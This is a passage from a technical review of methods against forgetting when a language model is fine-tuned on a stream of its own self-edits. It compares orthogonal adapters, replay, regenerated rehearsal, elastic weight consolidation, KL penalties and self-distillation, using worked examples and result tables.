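Wang, Chen and colleagues tested O-LoRA on sequences of 5 and 15 text-classification and comprehension tasks with T5-large, an older language model. The table gives average accuracy after the last task:

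| Training | 5 tasks | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter, trained on each task in turn | 43.7% | 1.6% |
| New adapter for each task, earlier ones frozen | 66.4% | 61.2% |
| O-LoRA | 75.8% | 69.6% |
| All tasks together | 80.0% | 76.5% |

Most of the improvement on 15 tasks came from starting a new adapter for each task. With only one adapter, every task rewrites the same small matrices. The resulting 1.6% accuracy is far worse than guessing, so the model was probably answering old tasks with the labels of newer ones. Keeping frozen adapters active gives the same outputs as merging them, so the second row is the closest comparison to SEAL if SEAL merged its adapters one by one. If SEAL instead kept training a single adapter, starting a new one for each edit might prevent a good part of its forgetting.

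The orthogonality penalty itself added 8.4 points on 15 tasks, but it has not produced a similar gain on single facts. O'Neill and colleagues ran their 20-fact stream with and without O-LoRA's penalty. The penalty cut the average overlap between adapters from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale from 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (identical). Accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, a difference too small to establish a benefit from three runs. Steele likewise found no significant gain from O-LoRA on a sequence of image tasks, where the adapters' directions were already far apart.

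One reason may be that the adapters hardly overlapped before the penalty, about as little as sixteen random directions among a few thousand. Another may be that an old adapter's A only approximates the inputs that its edit depends on. Suppose A₁ = (1, 0, 0), A₂ = (0, 1, 0) and the old question reaches the layer as (0.8, 0.6, 0). The two adapters are orthogonal, but A₂ still responds to the old question with a strength of 0.6.

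Descriptions of O-LoRA also differ on which of the two matrices the method constrains. The original paper's formulas constrain the output matrix, called B here, and *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) describes the method the same way. *CoDe-LoRA* (2026) describes a constraint on the input matrix, which is the version O'Neill and colleagues used. In the bridge example, orthogonal outputs would force B₂ to be a multiple of (0, 1). This would stop the second edit from canceling the first, but most of the new shift would still apply to the Harrow question.

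O-LoRA also needs much more storage and computation over hundreds of edits, because it compares each new adapter with all the old ones. Merging the adapters keeps the running model at its original size, but the penalty still needs the earlier matrices. *Towards Continual Motion-Language Agents* (2026) describes a version that merges after every task and keeps a copy of each past A to compute the penalty. For a weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a rank-32 A holds 128,000 numbers, so after 125 edits the copies take up as much space as the matrix itself. By then, the edits could also have used up all 4,000 orthogonal directions, and any further edit would have to overlap with earlier ones.

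*Merge before Forget* (Qiao and Mahdavi, 2025) introduces a successor, SLAO, that avoids this growth by keeping a single shared adapter, which makes it better suited to long streams. Each new task starts from orthogonal directions extracted from the previous task's adapter. After training, SLAO combines the result with the shared adapter, using weights that change over time to balance old knowledge against new. It treats the A and B matrices separately because Qiao and Mahdavi found, across 15 tasks, that the A matrices were much more alike than the B matrices.

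SLAO uses the same amount of memory however many edits arrive, and it doesn't need to compare against every past adapter. But hundreds of edits must share one adapter of fixed rank, and they arrive in sequence rather than together as in SEAL's 200-passage run. How adapters are combined also matters. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) warns that adding up N separately trained adapters, instead of averaging them, changes the base model N times too much. But plain averaging would leave each of a hundred edits with only 1% of its strength.

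Whether one variant beats another can also depend on the learning rate. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared nine variants of LoRA with the original and found that their best results were within 1–2% of each other once each one's learning rate was tuned. The paper measured learning rather than forgetting, but a test of forgetting at a single learning rate could mislead in the same way.

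### One adapter for each edit

Keeping each edit in its own adapter is the surest way to stop edits from overwriting each other. The base model stays frozen, and a selector routes each question to an adapter. In Steele's test on five language tasks, separate rank-8 adapters had no forgetting and reached 70.4% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for ordinary LoRA. This result assumes that the system uses the right adapter for each task.

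The selector chooses an adapter using only the wording of the user's question. *UniAdapt* (2024) converts sentences into vectors that represent their meaning, stores them in a searchable index, and routes a question to a stored edit if the two are close enough. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) also selects adapters by meaning and leaves the base model frozen. As edits accumulate, more of them resemble each other, which presumably makes choosing between them harder. A question that combines two edits, such as which of two bridges opened first, may need both adapters at once.

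Storage grows with every edit. For a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix, 300 rank-32 adapters take nearly five times as much space as the matrix itself. At rank one, they would take 15% as much space as the matrix. *ELDER* (2024) reduces storage by giving each edit a combination of adapters from a shared pool and training a router to pick the same combination when someone rephrases the question. Sixteen adapters taken two at a time give 120 combinations, but two edits that share an adapter can interfere with each other again. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) describes GainLoRA, which adds an adapter for each task and trains gates that set how much each one contributes.

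If each edit had its own adapter, later edits would not change the weights of earlier ones, so a forgetting penalty would have little to measure there. An earlier fact could still become unavailable if the selector that chooses the adapter confused it with a newer fact. To train the model to write self-edits that are easy to tell apart, the reward would have to include accuracy on earlier questions, measured with the selector running.

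## Replay: training again on earlier material

In *replay*, also called rehearsal, the model trains at every update on the new self-edit and some earlier material. When Zweiger and colleagues trained on 200 passages together, later steps could repair damage from earlier ones. Replay provides part of this advantage when the model receives passages one at a time. A forgetting penalty becomes less useful as replay repairs more of the damage.

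### One update with replay

Suppose a model has already been trained on 40 self-edits and writes another for passage 41. The training program draws five of the 40 stored self-edits at random, mixes their lines with the new ones, trains one new adapter on the mixture and merges it into the model. It then adds self-edit 41 to the store. A hundred self-edits of ten lines each take up only about a tenth of a megabyte.

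If S is the sample of k old self-edits, the inner update minimizes a weighted sum:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/k) · Σⱼ∈S Lⱼ(θ)

Each term is the model's error in predicting the text of one self-edit, and λ sets the weight of the old material. SEAL corresponds to λ = 0. With λ = k, every old self-edit in the sample has the same weight as the new one.

The gradient condition from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato explains why this helps. With a single replayed self-edit j, a small step changes its error by approximately

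−η · (⟨g, gⱼ⟩ + λ‖gⱼ‖²).

The second term always lowers the old error. While the model still performs well on the old material, gⱼ is close to zero and replay has almost no effect. Once the new training starts to raise the old error, gⱼ grows and replay counteracts the increase.

In the example of the two bridges, the second adapter spoiled the answer to the Harrow question because it also responded to that question. If the training data also include the Harrow question, the adapter has to preserve that answer while producing the new one. A rank-one adapter can do both, with A₂ = (0, 1) and B₂ = (−4/3, 5/3). The Harrow question keeps its shift of (1, 0), and the new question gets exactly (0, 1). Replay therefore leads to the orthogonal direction without an orthogonality penalty.

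But B₂ is now about two-thirds longer. Suppose a third old question, which was not in the sample, reaches the layer as (0, 1). The second edit moves its output by (−1.33, 1.67) with replay, compared with (−0.48, 0.6) without it. Replay protects the sampled edits but can shift some of the damage to edits outside the sample, so the number of edits the sample covers matters.

### The cost over 100 edits

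Under full replay, update t trains on all t self-edits so far. Over 100 edits, that makes

1 + 2 + … + 100 = (100 × 101)/2 = 5,050

self-edit trainings, compared with 100 without replay. With a fixed sample of five, the first five updates train on 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 self-edits, because the store is still filling up, and the other 95 train on six each. The total is 15 + 570 = 585. The gap widens as the stream gets longer: 1,000 edits would take 500,500 trainings with full replay and 5,985 with the sample.

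At SEAL's 30 to 45 seconds per self-edit, 100 edits would take about an hour without replay, five to seven hours with a sample of five, and roughly two days with full replay. These figures are somewhat too high because they include testing. The added time is a bigger problem in the outer loop, where Wang and colleagues try ten candidate updates for each of 50 passages in a round, or 500 in total. Replaying up to five earlier self-edits per update would raise that to 2,850 self-edit trainings.

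Random sampling also replays earlier self-edits more often than later ones. Over the whole stream, the first self-edit returns about 19 times on average, the fiftieth three or four times, and the ninetieth about once in every two streams. By the last update, each old self-edit has a 5% chance of being sampled. SEAL trains on each line as a separate document, so the program could instead draw one line from each of 50 old self-edits, using the same amount of computation as five complete ones. This would give far more passages some protection, although none would be rehearsed in full.

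### Stored passages and stored self-edits

Replay can use the original passages, the self-edits the model wrote about them, or new text the model produces from memory. The original passages contain none of the model's mistakes, but SEAL's model learned very little from them alone. Stored self-edits put the same content into more useful forms, but every replay reinforces any errors in them, such as the illegal gold mining that SEAL's model added to a passage about mapmaking.

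A system could also keep the passage and have the current model write a new self-edit for each replay. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) offers indirect support for this. It studied reasoning adapters that trained repeatedly on the same solution to each problem and then lost accuracy in later training. Using a new correct solution each time a problem was repeated prevented the loss, but required eight correct solutions per problem instead of one. SEAL trains on the same text ten times in each inner update, so its edits might be fragile for a similar reason.

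A small amount of ordinary replay also worked in the same study. When 6.25% of each batch came from the model's own earlier training texts, the extra loss from repetition fell from 13.1 points to 1.1, which was indistinguishable from zero. The test covered only the gentler of the later training stages, so this amount may not be enough against a more damaging update.

The closest result for a sequence of updates comes from *In-Cell Learning* (2026), in which a model updated its weights on six tasks in turn. When half of each task's training material came from earlier tasks, the model kept 84.8% of its recall on the first task after five further updates, compared with 19.3% without replay. Average recall over all six tasks ended at 31.0% with replay, up from 12.6% without it, but this was still only about half of what joint training achieved. Scores on general text hardly changed. The model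 learned the newest task less well with replay, and the paper leaves open whether the better recall of earlier tasks would still be worth that loss in longer sequences or with less replay.

On one of the six tasks, the model's recall was slightly better at the end than right after it had learned the task. Replaying stored material can therefore restore knowledge that an earlier update damaged, as well as slow forgetting.

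### Material the model regenerates

A developer who fine-tunes a public model usually doesn't have its original training data. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, had the model produce a substitute in three steps:

1. The base model, before any of the new training, reads two sample exercises from an earlier task and writes similar ones. The group used the base model because fine-tuning tends to weaken a model's ability to imitate examples in its prompt.
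2. The latest model discards the answers to these exercises and writes its own, since only the latest model has learned the task.
3. A clustering program sorts the exercises into 20 groups and keeps those nearest to the center of each group.

Llama-2-7b was trained on five tasks in sequence, such as summarization and translation, with 2,000 examples each. The table gives averages over three task orders. The score measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100, and the last column shows how much the scores on earlier tasks changed from their first values.

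| Training | Final score | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 19.0 | −42.4 |
| 1% of stored examples | 49.7 | −4.0 |
| 10% of stored examples | 50.3 | −3.0 |
| Self-synthesized examples, 10% | 52.2 | −0.8 |
| All tasks together | 53.1 | |

The synthetic examples did better than the same number of real ones. Real questions with answers from the latest model also did better than fully real examples, so the benefit seems to come from the model's own answers, which are closer to what it would already write. The method still needs some stored data, because the sample exercises came from 1% of the training data, but sample exercises that the model had never trained on worked almost as well.

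*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that keeps a small set of real prompts from earlier tasks, has the latest model answer them, and trains again only on the answers that score well on the task. On TRACE, a sequence of varied language tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost an average of 13.9 points on earlier tasks without replay. The method reduced the loss to 2.3 points when it kept 1% of the old prompts and to 0.7 points when it kept 10%. At 1%, the loss was 46% smaller than with ordinary replay of stored examples.

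Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, did not use stored prompts. They froze a copy of the model before each new task and sampled replay text from the copy. In a small test with four tasks, such as adding numbers and sorting digits, a model with two million weights completely forgot the earlier tasks without replay but forgot nothing with it. They also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Given only the marker that opens a document, the frozen copy produced text resembling its pretraining data, including the start of a medical trial report, a piece on Cinderella and some Python code. Replaying such samples almost eliminated the declines on three tests of science and general knowledge. The replay term here kept the model's predictions close to those of the copy, which is a form of distillation.

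Replay also weakened the link between learning rate and forgetting in this group's experiments. With replay, small models could learn Spanish quickly, at a high learning rate, without losing much of their English. But a model with six million weights that had trained on 17,000 tokens per weight had almost no spare capacity, so it could learn more Spanish only by getting worse at English.

The broadest recent test of replay is in *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (Cho, Chunara and Behrouz, 2026). A frozen copy of the model generated questions and answers for four familiar tasks, and the model trained on these together with 1,024 medical exam questions. The group then tested it on four other tasks that were not replayed. They define retention as the share of previously correct answers that stay correct, which is stricter than comparing averages because newly correct answers can't offset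 lost ones. Over two runs without replay, an average of 3.56% of answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so overall accuracy barely changed. With replay of all four familiar tasks, retention on the other four was 88.7% for a model with 0.6 billion weights, 93.3% at 1.7 billion and 96.0% at 4 billion. Replaying only two of the familiar tasks lowered retention by three to four points.

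Replay can reduce the gain on the new task when it takes the place of new examples. In a separate test on the largest model, Cho and colleagues used 59 of 256 training examples, or 23%, for replay. With generated answers, the worst loss on any other task shrank from 1.56 points to 0.68, but the gain on the medical questions fell from 1.17 points to 0.49. With stored examples, the worst loss was 0.88 points and the gain was 0.98. This test had only two runs per method, and part of the protection may simply come from training less on the new task.

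### Skills, facts and regenerated errors

Almost all of these experiments use replay to protect skills. A model can rehearse a skill like addition on any new examples, which is why unfamiliar exercises worked nearly as well as the original ones for Huang and colleagues. But a self-edit mostly carries particular facts, and a model can't rehearse a fact, such as the year the Harrow Bridge opened, on passages that don't state it.

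Sampling without a specific prompt is unlikely to produce that fact. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) describes generating 300 texts of up to 384 tokens before each new task, all from the same one-token prompt. If one text in 10,000 mentioned the bridge, a batch of 300 would include it about 3% of the time. Such samples could protect abilities learned in pretraining, which the accuracy matrix hardly covers, but they would not rehearse most earlier edits. To regenerate a particular edit, the system has to store at least a cue, such as the passage's title.

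Even with the cue, the model may have partly forgotten the passage. When asked about the Harrow Bridge after 30 further edits, it might write that the bridge opened in 1913, which is wrong. Training on this sentence then makes the wrong year more likely the next time. If each regeneration had a 95% chance of keeping a given line correct, and each version replaced the last, the line would have a 36% chance of still being correct after 20 rounds. A stored self-edit can also contain a wrong year, but replaying it doesn't spread the error to other lines.

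Marek and colleagues freeze a copy of the model before each update, which prevents errors from building up within that update. Errors can still build up across updates, because each new copy includes the damage from the previous update. The model trains on the copy's own output, so even perfect replay only prevents further loss and can't recover the correct year.

The evidence supports the concern, though none of it comes from regenerated facts. Huang and colleagues found more forgetting when they kept the base model's unreliable answers instead of having the latest model rewrite them. In *On-Policy Replay*, replaying low-scoring answers did worse than replaying the stored originals. Filtering helps, but a filter for facts needs the correct answer, and a system that has stored the correct answer could replay it directly. In the test with 59 replay examples, Cho and colleagues checked the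 generated answers for valid format but not for correctness. This did little visible harm over one update, but they tested two successive updates only once, with mixed results.

For a stream of self-edits, storing the text therefore looks like the better choice. Regeneration makes most sense for pretraining material that the developer doesn't have. Developers can also combine the two methods. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super, a large open model, with replay text taken partly from the model's published training data and partly from its own outputs.

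### How much replay is enough

*SuRe* (2025) varied the amount of replay over a long sequence of language tasks while keeping the store at 300 examples. These are the final accuracies for random selection and for a version that gives priority to the examples the model finds most surprising:

| Old examples per new example | Random | Most surprising |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 2 | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| 1 per 4 | 70.6% | 73.2% |
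| 1 per 8 | 70.3% | 70.1% |
| 1 per 16 | 66.3% | 68.4% |

With random selection, cutting replay to a quarter lowered performance by less than one point, but halving it again lowered performance by another four. Continued pretraining shows similar diminishing returns with larger amounts of replay. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a model with six billion weights trained on English, then French, then German text. Its average validation loss, where lower is better, was 1.47 without replay, 1.08 with 25% replay and 0.97 with 50%.

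*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that 10% replay was enough to preserve much of a model's old factual knowledge, and that replay covering a wide range of facts preserved more than narrower replay of the same size. This favors replaying single lines from many old self-edits over replaying a few self-edits in full.

Replay can also help a model learn the new material. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that mixing generic text into the fine-tuning data let a model reach the same performance with less new data, by a factor of 1.87 for instruction-following, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. It is unclear whether the same would hold for a ten-line self-edit.

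These percentages don't transfer directly to self-edits. Replaying five old self-edits with each new one makes old material 83% of the training text, a larger share than in any of these studies, but covers only 5% of the stored self-edits by the end of a 100-edit stream. Replaying them also multiplies the training steps by six unless the program makes fewer passes through the data. If the program keeps the number of steps fixed, only a sixth of them train the model on the new passage, and the model may not learn it.

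### The missing experiment on self-edits

No published experiment appears to apply replay to accumulated SEAL-style self-edits. Zweiger and colleagues measured the decline without any mechanism against forgetting. Wang and colleagues exclude replay from their problem definition and keep past passages and questions during training only to compute the reward. *SPA* (2026), which trains models on synthetic text derived from SQuAD, also leaves out replay to compare only the quality of the text.

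A simple experiment could compare three ways of training the model on the same stream of stored self-edits: with no replay, with five complete old self-edits replayed per update, and with 50 single lines replayed per update. Each would use the same number of training steps. Repeating the experiment with self-edits from a model trained with a forgetting penalty would show whether the penalty still helps when replay is used. If this small amount of replay closed most of the gap to joint training, the penalty would be worth using only if it prevented enough of the remaining forgetting.

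## Regularization and training on the model's own outputs

Replay protects earlier edits by training on them again. *Regularization* instead adds a term to the training loss that grows as the model moves away from its earlier state. The term can measure the change in the weights or in the outputs, and some versions need no stored text. The model can also stay close to its earlier state without such a term if it trains on text it would have produced anyway. Self-edits mostly don't meet this condition, even though the model writes them.

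### Elastic weight consolidation

James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced the best-known penalty on weights, *elastic weight consolidation*, in 2017. After a network has learned task A, it trains on task B with the loss

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here L_B is the error on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ* is the value it had at the end of task A. The constant λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. Fᵢ is the *Fisher information* of weight i, which sets how firmly the penalty holds that particular weight in place:

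Fᵢ = E[(∂ log p(y | x, θ*) / ∂θᵢ)²].

The average runs over inputs x from task A and outputs y drawn from the network's own predictions. If a small change in a weight hardly affects those predictions, Fᵢ is close to zero and the weight can change freely.

In the two-bridge example, the Harrow question reaches the layer as (1, 0), so only the first column of the weight matrix affects the answer. If we measure error as a squared distance, a weight's Fisher information is proportional to the square of the input it multiplies, so it is zero for every weight in the second column. With a large λ, the second edit therefore changes only the second column, by (−4/3, 5/3). Replay produced the same update, but here the model never trains on the Harrow question again.

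The example is favorable because the old question uses only one input. Suppose the question had instead reached the layer as (0.8, 0.6). The Fisher information would then be 0.64 in the first column and 0.36 in the second. Changing a row of the matrix by (0.6, −0.8) doesn't affect the old answer, because the two effects cancel, while changing it by (0.8, 0.6) does as much damage as a change of that size can. Yet the penalty is 0.46 for the harmless change and 0.54 for the harmful one (leaving out λ/2), because the formula scores each weight separately. A version with an entry for every pair of weights would distinguish the two changes, but it would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with seven billion weights.

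Even the simple version takes a lot of memory for a large model, because it stores two extra numbers per weight, or 14 billion for Qwen2.5-7B. To protect what the model learned in pretraining, it also needs a sample of suitable text to estimate F. Totals for whole layers are much easier to handle, and Wang and colleagues examine them in their work on SCoL.

Adding each edit's Fisher information to a running total keeps storage constant, but the values in that total keep growing. After a hundred edits, they may hold so many weights in place that the model can hardly learn the next passage. Letting the old values fade would free the weights again but protect the earliest edits less. The old values are also out of date, because the weights have changed since they were computed.

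### Penalties on the model's outputs

A penalty on outputs avoids the question of which weights matter. If the earlier model gives each possible answer y a probability p(y), and the updated model gives it q(y), the *KL divergence* between them is

KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) · log(p(y)/q(y)).

The KL divergence between the earlier model p and the updated model q is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ. If p gives two answers 50% each and q gives them 90% and 10%, KL(p‖q) is 0.51. The order matters, since KL(q‖p) is 0.37. KL(p‖q), often called the forward direction, becomes very large when q gives almost no probability to an answer that was likely under p.

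The inner update would then minimize L_new + β · KL, where β sets the strength of the KL penalty. This penalty is closely related to Kirkpatrick's elastic weight consolidation. For small weight changes, the KL divergence on the old task is approximately a quadratic function of the change, with the full Fisher matrix as its coefficients. Elastic weight consolidation keeps only the diagonal of that matrix.

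To use such a penalty on self-edits, an experimenter has to choose the inputs on which to compare the two models. If she uses questions about earlier passages, she has to store them, and the method becomes a form of replay, much like the replay term that Marek and colleagues used. Questions about the new passage require no storage, but the edit is supposed to change the model's answers to them, so the penalty works against the edit.

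She also has to choose the earlier model. The original model knew nothing about the Harrow Bridge, so a penalty for moving away from it would push each new update to erase the earlier edits. A penalty for moving away from the most recent model doesn't have this fault, but a hundred small permitted changes can add up to a large one. (Hoy and Celik use KL divergence in another way, as one of the tests an edit can face before merging.)

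### Does KL on the new task predict forgetting?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) claim in *RL's Razor* that one can predict how much a model forgets, without testing it on earlier tasks, from the KL divergence between the original and updated models measured only on the new task.

They first compared two ways to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated fixed correct answers, which for the first two tasks came from other models. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote 64 answers to each question, and the GRPO algorithm, used without a KL penalty, made the correct ones more likely. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal accuracy on the new task, and measured forgetting on six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following.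 As accuracy on the new task rose, the reinforcement-learning models kept nearly their original scores on these tests, while the supervised models' scores fell, most steeply when trained on mathematics.

To look for the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues needed many more runs than a language model allows. They trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones in handwritten images, and counted any digit of the right parity as correct. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and its accuracy there showed how much it forgot. The table gives the share of the variation in forgetting (R²) that a fitted curve could explain from each kind of change:

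| Measured change | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original to updated model | 96% |
| KL divergence, updated to original model | 93% |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 80% |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 58% |
| Change in the network's internal activations | 55% |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 34% |

The fourth row is close to what elastic weight consolidation penalizes. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher information on the old task, but it still predicted forgetting less well than KL divergence on the new task. For the language models, KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. They don't know why a shift on the new task damages old knowledge.

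A calculation shows why reinforcement learning moves the model less than supervised training. Suppose a network must label an even digit with any even digit. Shown a 4, it gives 50% to "4", 10% to each other even digit and 10% to the odd digits together. Reinforcement learning filters the network's own answers. If it removes the odd digits and rescales the rest, the KL divergence KL(new‖old) is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. Supervised training that labels every even digit "0" also makes the network always right about parity, but the divergence is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. The group proves that filtering gives the distribution closest to the original among those containing only correct answers. They also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the closest solution the network can represent.

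When the network was then trained with supervised learning on the labels that solve the task with the least KL divergence, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. This is encouraging for SEAL, whose inner update is supervised fine-tuning. Such fine-tuning doesn't have to be destructive if the text is well chosen, and SEAL's outer loop is meant to improve that choice.

New facts, however, offer less choice among correct answers. By the same calculation, perfect accuracy on a question requires a divergence of at least −ln p, where p is the probability that the model already answers correctly. For a skill at which the model succeeds nine times in ten, the minimum is 0.11. For the year in which the Harrow Bridge opened, which the model might guess once in a thousand tries, it is 6.9. Only one year is correct, whereas there are five even digits, so training can't favor a correct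 answer closer to the model's existing outputs. It can only keep the wording familiar and avoid changing the rest of the model's behavior.

### How fresh the model's own text has to be

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran a similar comparison independently. They trained Llama and Qwen models of one to eight billion weights on instruction-following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Supervised fine-tuning used correct answers from a much larger Llama model. Forgetting was the average drop on the tasks the model hadn't trained on, together with a mathematics test and two safety tests. These are the results for the larger models, in percentage points:

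| Model and task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

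GRPO normally includes a KL penalty, which could have explained why it causes little forgetting. Chen and colleagues removed the penalty, and the balance between learning and forgetting stayed about the same, except when they trained Llama models on instructions. They also tried REINFORCE, an older algorithm that, unlike GRPO, doesn't compare each answer with others in a group. It learned less than GRPO but caused similarly little forgetting in most cases. Shenfeld and colleagues had ruled out another explanation, that training the model away from wrong answers protects its old abilities. An algorithm that used only the model's correct answers protected them about as well as GRPO did.

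That leaves *on-policy data*, meaning text sampled from the model in its current state. To test how current the text has to be, Chen and colleagues had the initial model write answers, kept the correct ones, and trained on these for two epochs (passes through the data). The models still forgot a lot, even though they had written all of the text themselves. After training on general knowledge, the smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks and the smallest Qwen model lost 14.0, compared with 0.3 and 0.5 under GRPO.

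When the two Qwen models in this test instead wrote new answers at the start of each epoch, they showed only mild forgetting or none, and they roughly matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. SEAL's outer loop is very similar to this procedure, so it may cause little forgetting. But the inner updates go through the same fixed list ten times.

### Results that conflict with the KL account

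Chen and colleagues also tested whether KL divergence explains forgetting in their two smallest models. GRPO produced the smallest divergences and the smallest drops in performance, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting across all models, methods and tasks was only 0.52.

The two kinds of supervised training fit the account worst. Two models and three tasks allow six comparisons between fine-tuning on the initial model's answers and fine-tuning on the larger model's. In four of them, the version with the higher KL divergence forgot less. For instance, when the smallest Llama model trained on Countdown, the larger model's answers led to a divergence of 1,255 and a drop of 24.2 points, while its own answers led to a divergence of 797 and a drop of 25.3 points. Some of these gaps are small, and Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, so noise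 could have reversed one or two of the comparisons, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

KL divergence on questions about the new passage would be a convenient substitute for a forgetting penalty in the reward, because it needs no questions about earlier passages. But SEAL's outer loop has to rank five self-edits for the same passage, all of them text for supervised fine-tuning, and the evidence for KL comes mostly from much larger differences, such as the one between supervised and reinforcement learning. The evidence also comes from tests of abilities the model had before any fine-tuning. Whether KL predicts damage to an earlier edit is an open question. One could test this by computing the divergence for each candidate in a stream and comparing it with the drop in performance on earlier passages.

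A second difficulty comes from *evolution strategies*, which train a model without gradients. The algorithm tries many random changes to the weights and moves them toward the versions that score best. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that this nearly matches GRPO on the new task but steadily erodes an earlier skill. It attributes the forgetting to the weight changes, which were a thousand times as large as GRPO's after the same number of updates and spread over far more weights. In *RL's Razor*, by contrast, the size of the weight change predicted forgetting poorly. The same paper also reports that reinforcement learning seems to change few weights only because a common number format rounds away the smallest changes.

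The two findings can both be true, because a drift that large probably also shifts the model's outputs, and KL divergence would then predict the same damage. The result still counts against the simple rule that a model is safe from forgetting when it learns from its own answers, because evolution strategies also learn by scoring answers from slightly altered copies of the model. But the study tracked only one earlier skill while the model trained on Countdown.

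One remedy for such drift is *anchored weight decay*. Ordinary weight decay pulls every weight a little toward zero at each step. The anchored version pulls it toward its value before training, θ₀:

θ ← θ − ηλ(θ − θ₀).

This amounts to elastic weight consolidation with the same Fisher information for every weight, so it needs no old data. It should especially suit evolution strategies, because their random noise also moves weights that hardly affect the new task. Nothing else would pull those weights back, while the reward keeps pushing the useful weights toward their new values. With many self-edits in sequence, θ₀ would have to be the weights after the latest merge, because anchoring to the original weights would gradually undo every edit.

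### Why a self-edit is off-policy

SEAL's model writes a self-edit with the passage in its prompt, but the inner update trains it to produce the same text without the passage. With the passage, the model can easily write "The ferry ran for 127 years", since 1931 minus 1804 is 127. Without it, nothing makes 127 more likely than any other number. The line is therefore about as unlikely for the model being updated as if another model had written it.

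Writing a new list before each of the ten passes might reduce the damage from repetition, but it would not solve this, because each list would still depend on a passage that the model no longer sees when it trains. Leaving the passage out from the start doesn't work either, because the model would guess when the bridge opened, and reinforcement learning can't strengthen a correct answer that the model never gives.

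The mismatch is larger for some words than for others. In "Before 1931, people crossed the river at Harrow by ferry," a model without the passage could predict most of the words once the sentence is under way, but it needs to learn the year. Ordinary fine-tuning still trains it to reproduce every word, including incidental phrasing that carries no information about the bridge.

### Self-distillation

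Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose a method that trains on the model's own answers even when those answers are wrong. The same model plays two parts. As the student, it sees only a question. As the teacher, it also sees the material and a worked answer. Each step of training goes as follows:

1. The student answers the question.
2. The teacher reads the student's answer and computes, at each point in it, how likely each possible next word would be.
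3. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

Suppose the student writes "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1890." The student and teacher largely agree on the first five words, so training changes little there. The teacher puts nearly all its probability for the year on 1931, so training mainly changes the student's prediction of the year. If the student's phrasing is unusual, the teacher has to continue from it rather than substitute its own.

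The group trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, tool use or medical questions. The table shows accuracy on the new task and the average over the same six tests of older abilities as in *RL's Razor*, on which the untrained model scored 65.5%:

| New task | Untrained model | Supervised: new task | Supervised: older abilities | Self-distillation: new task | Self-distillation: older abilities |
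|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1% | 66.2% | 53.4% | 70.2% | 64.5% |
| Tool use | 42.9% | 63.2% | 56.0% | 70.6% | 65.4% |
| Medicine | 30.1% | 35.5% | 60.2% | 40.2% | 65.4% |

Some losses don't show in the averages. After self-distillation on chemistry, the instruction-following score fell from 74.3% to 66.8%, compared with 35.3% after supervised fine-tuning.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues also trained one model on the three tasks in sequence. With self-distillation, it learned each new task and kept its accuracy on the others. With supervised fine-tuning, accuracy on each task dropped as soon as training on the next one began. They plot these results on a scale from 0 (the untrained model) to 1 (the best score of either method), so the plot doesn't show the loss in percentage points. The experiment also used three long stages of skill training, which is quite different from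 applying a hundred short edits.

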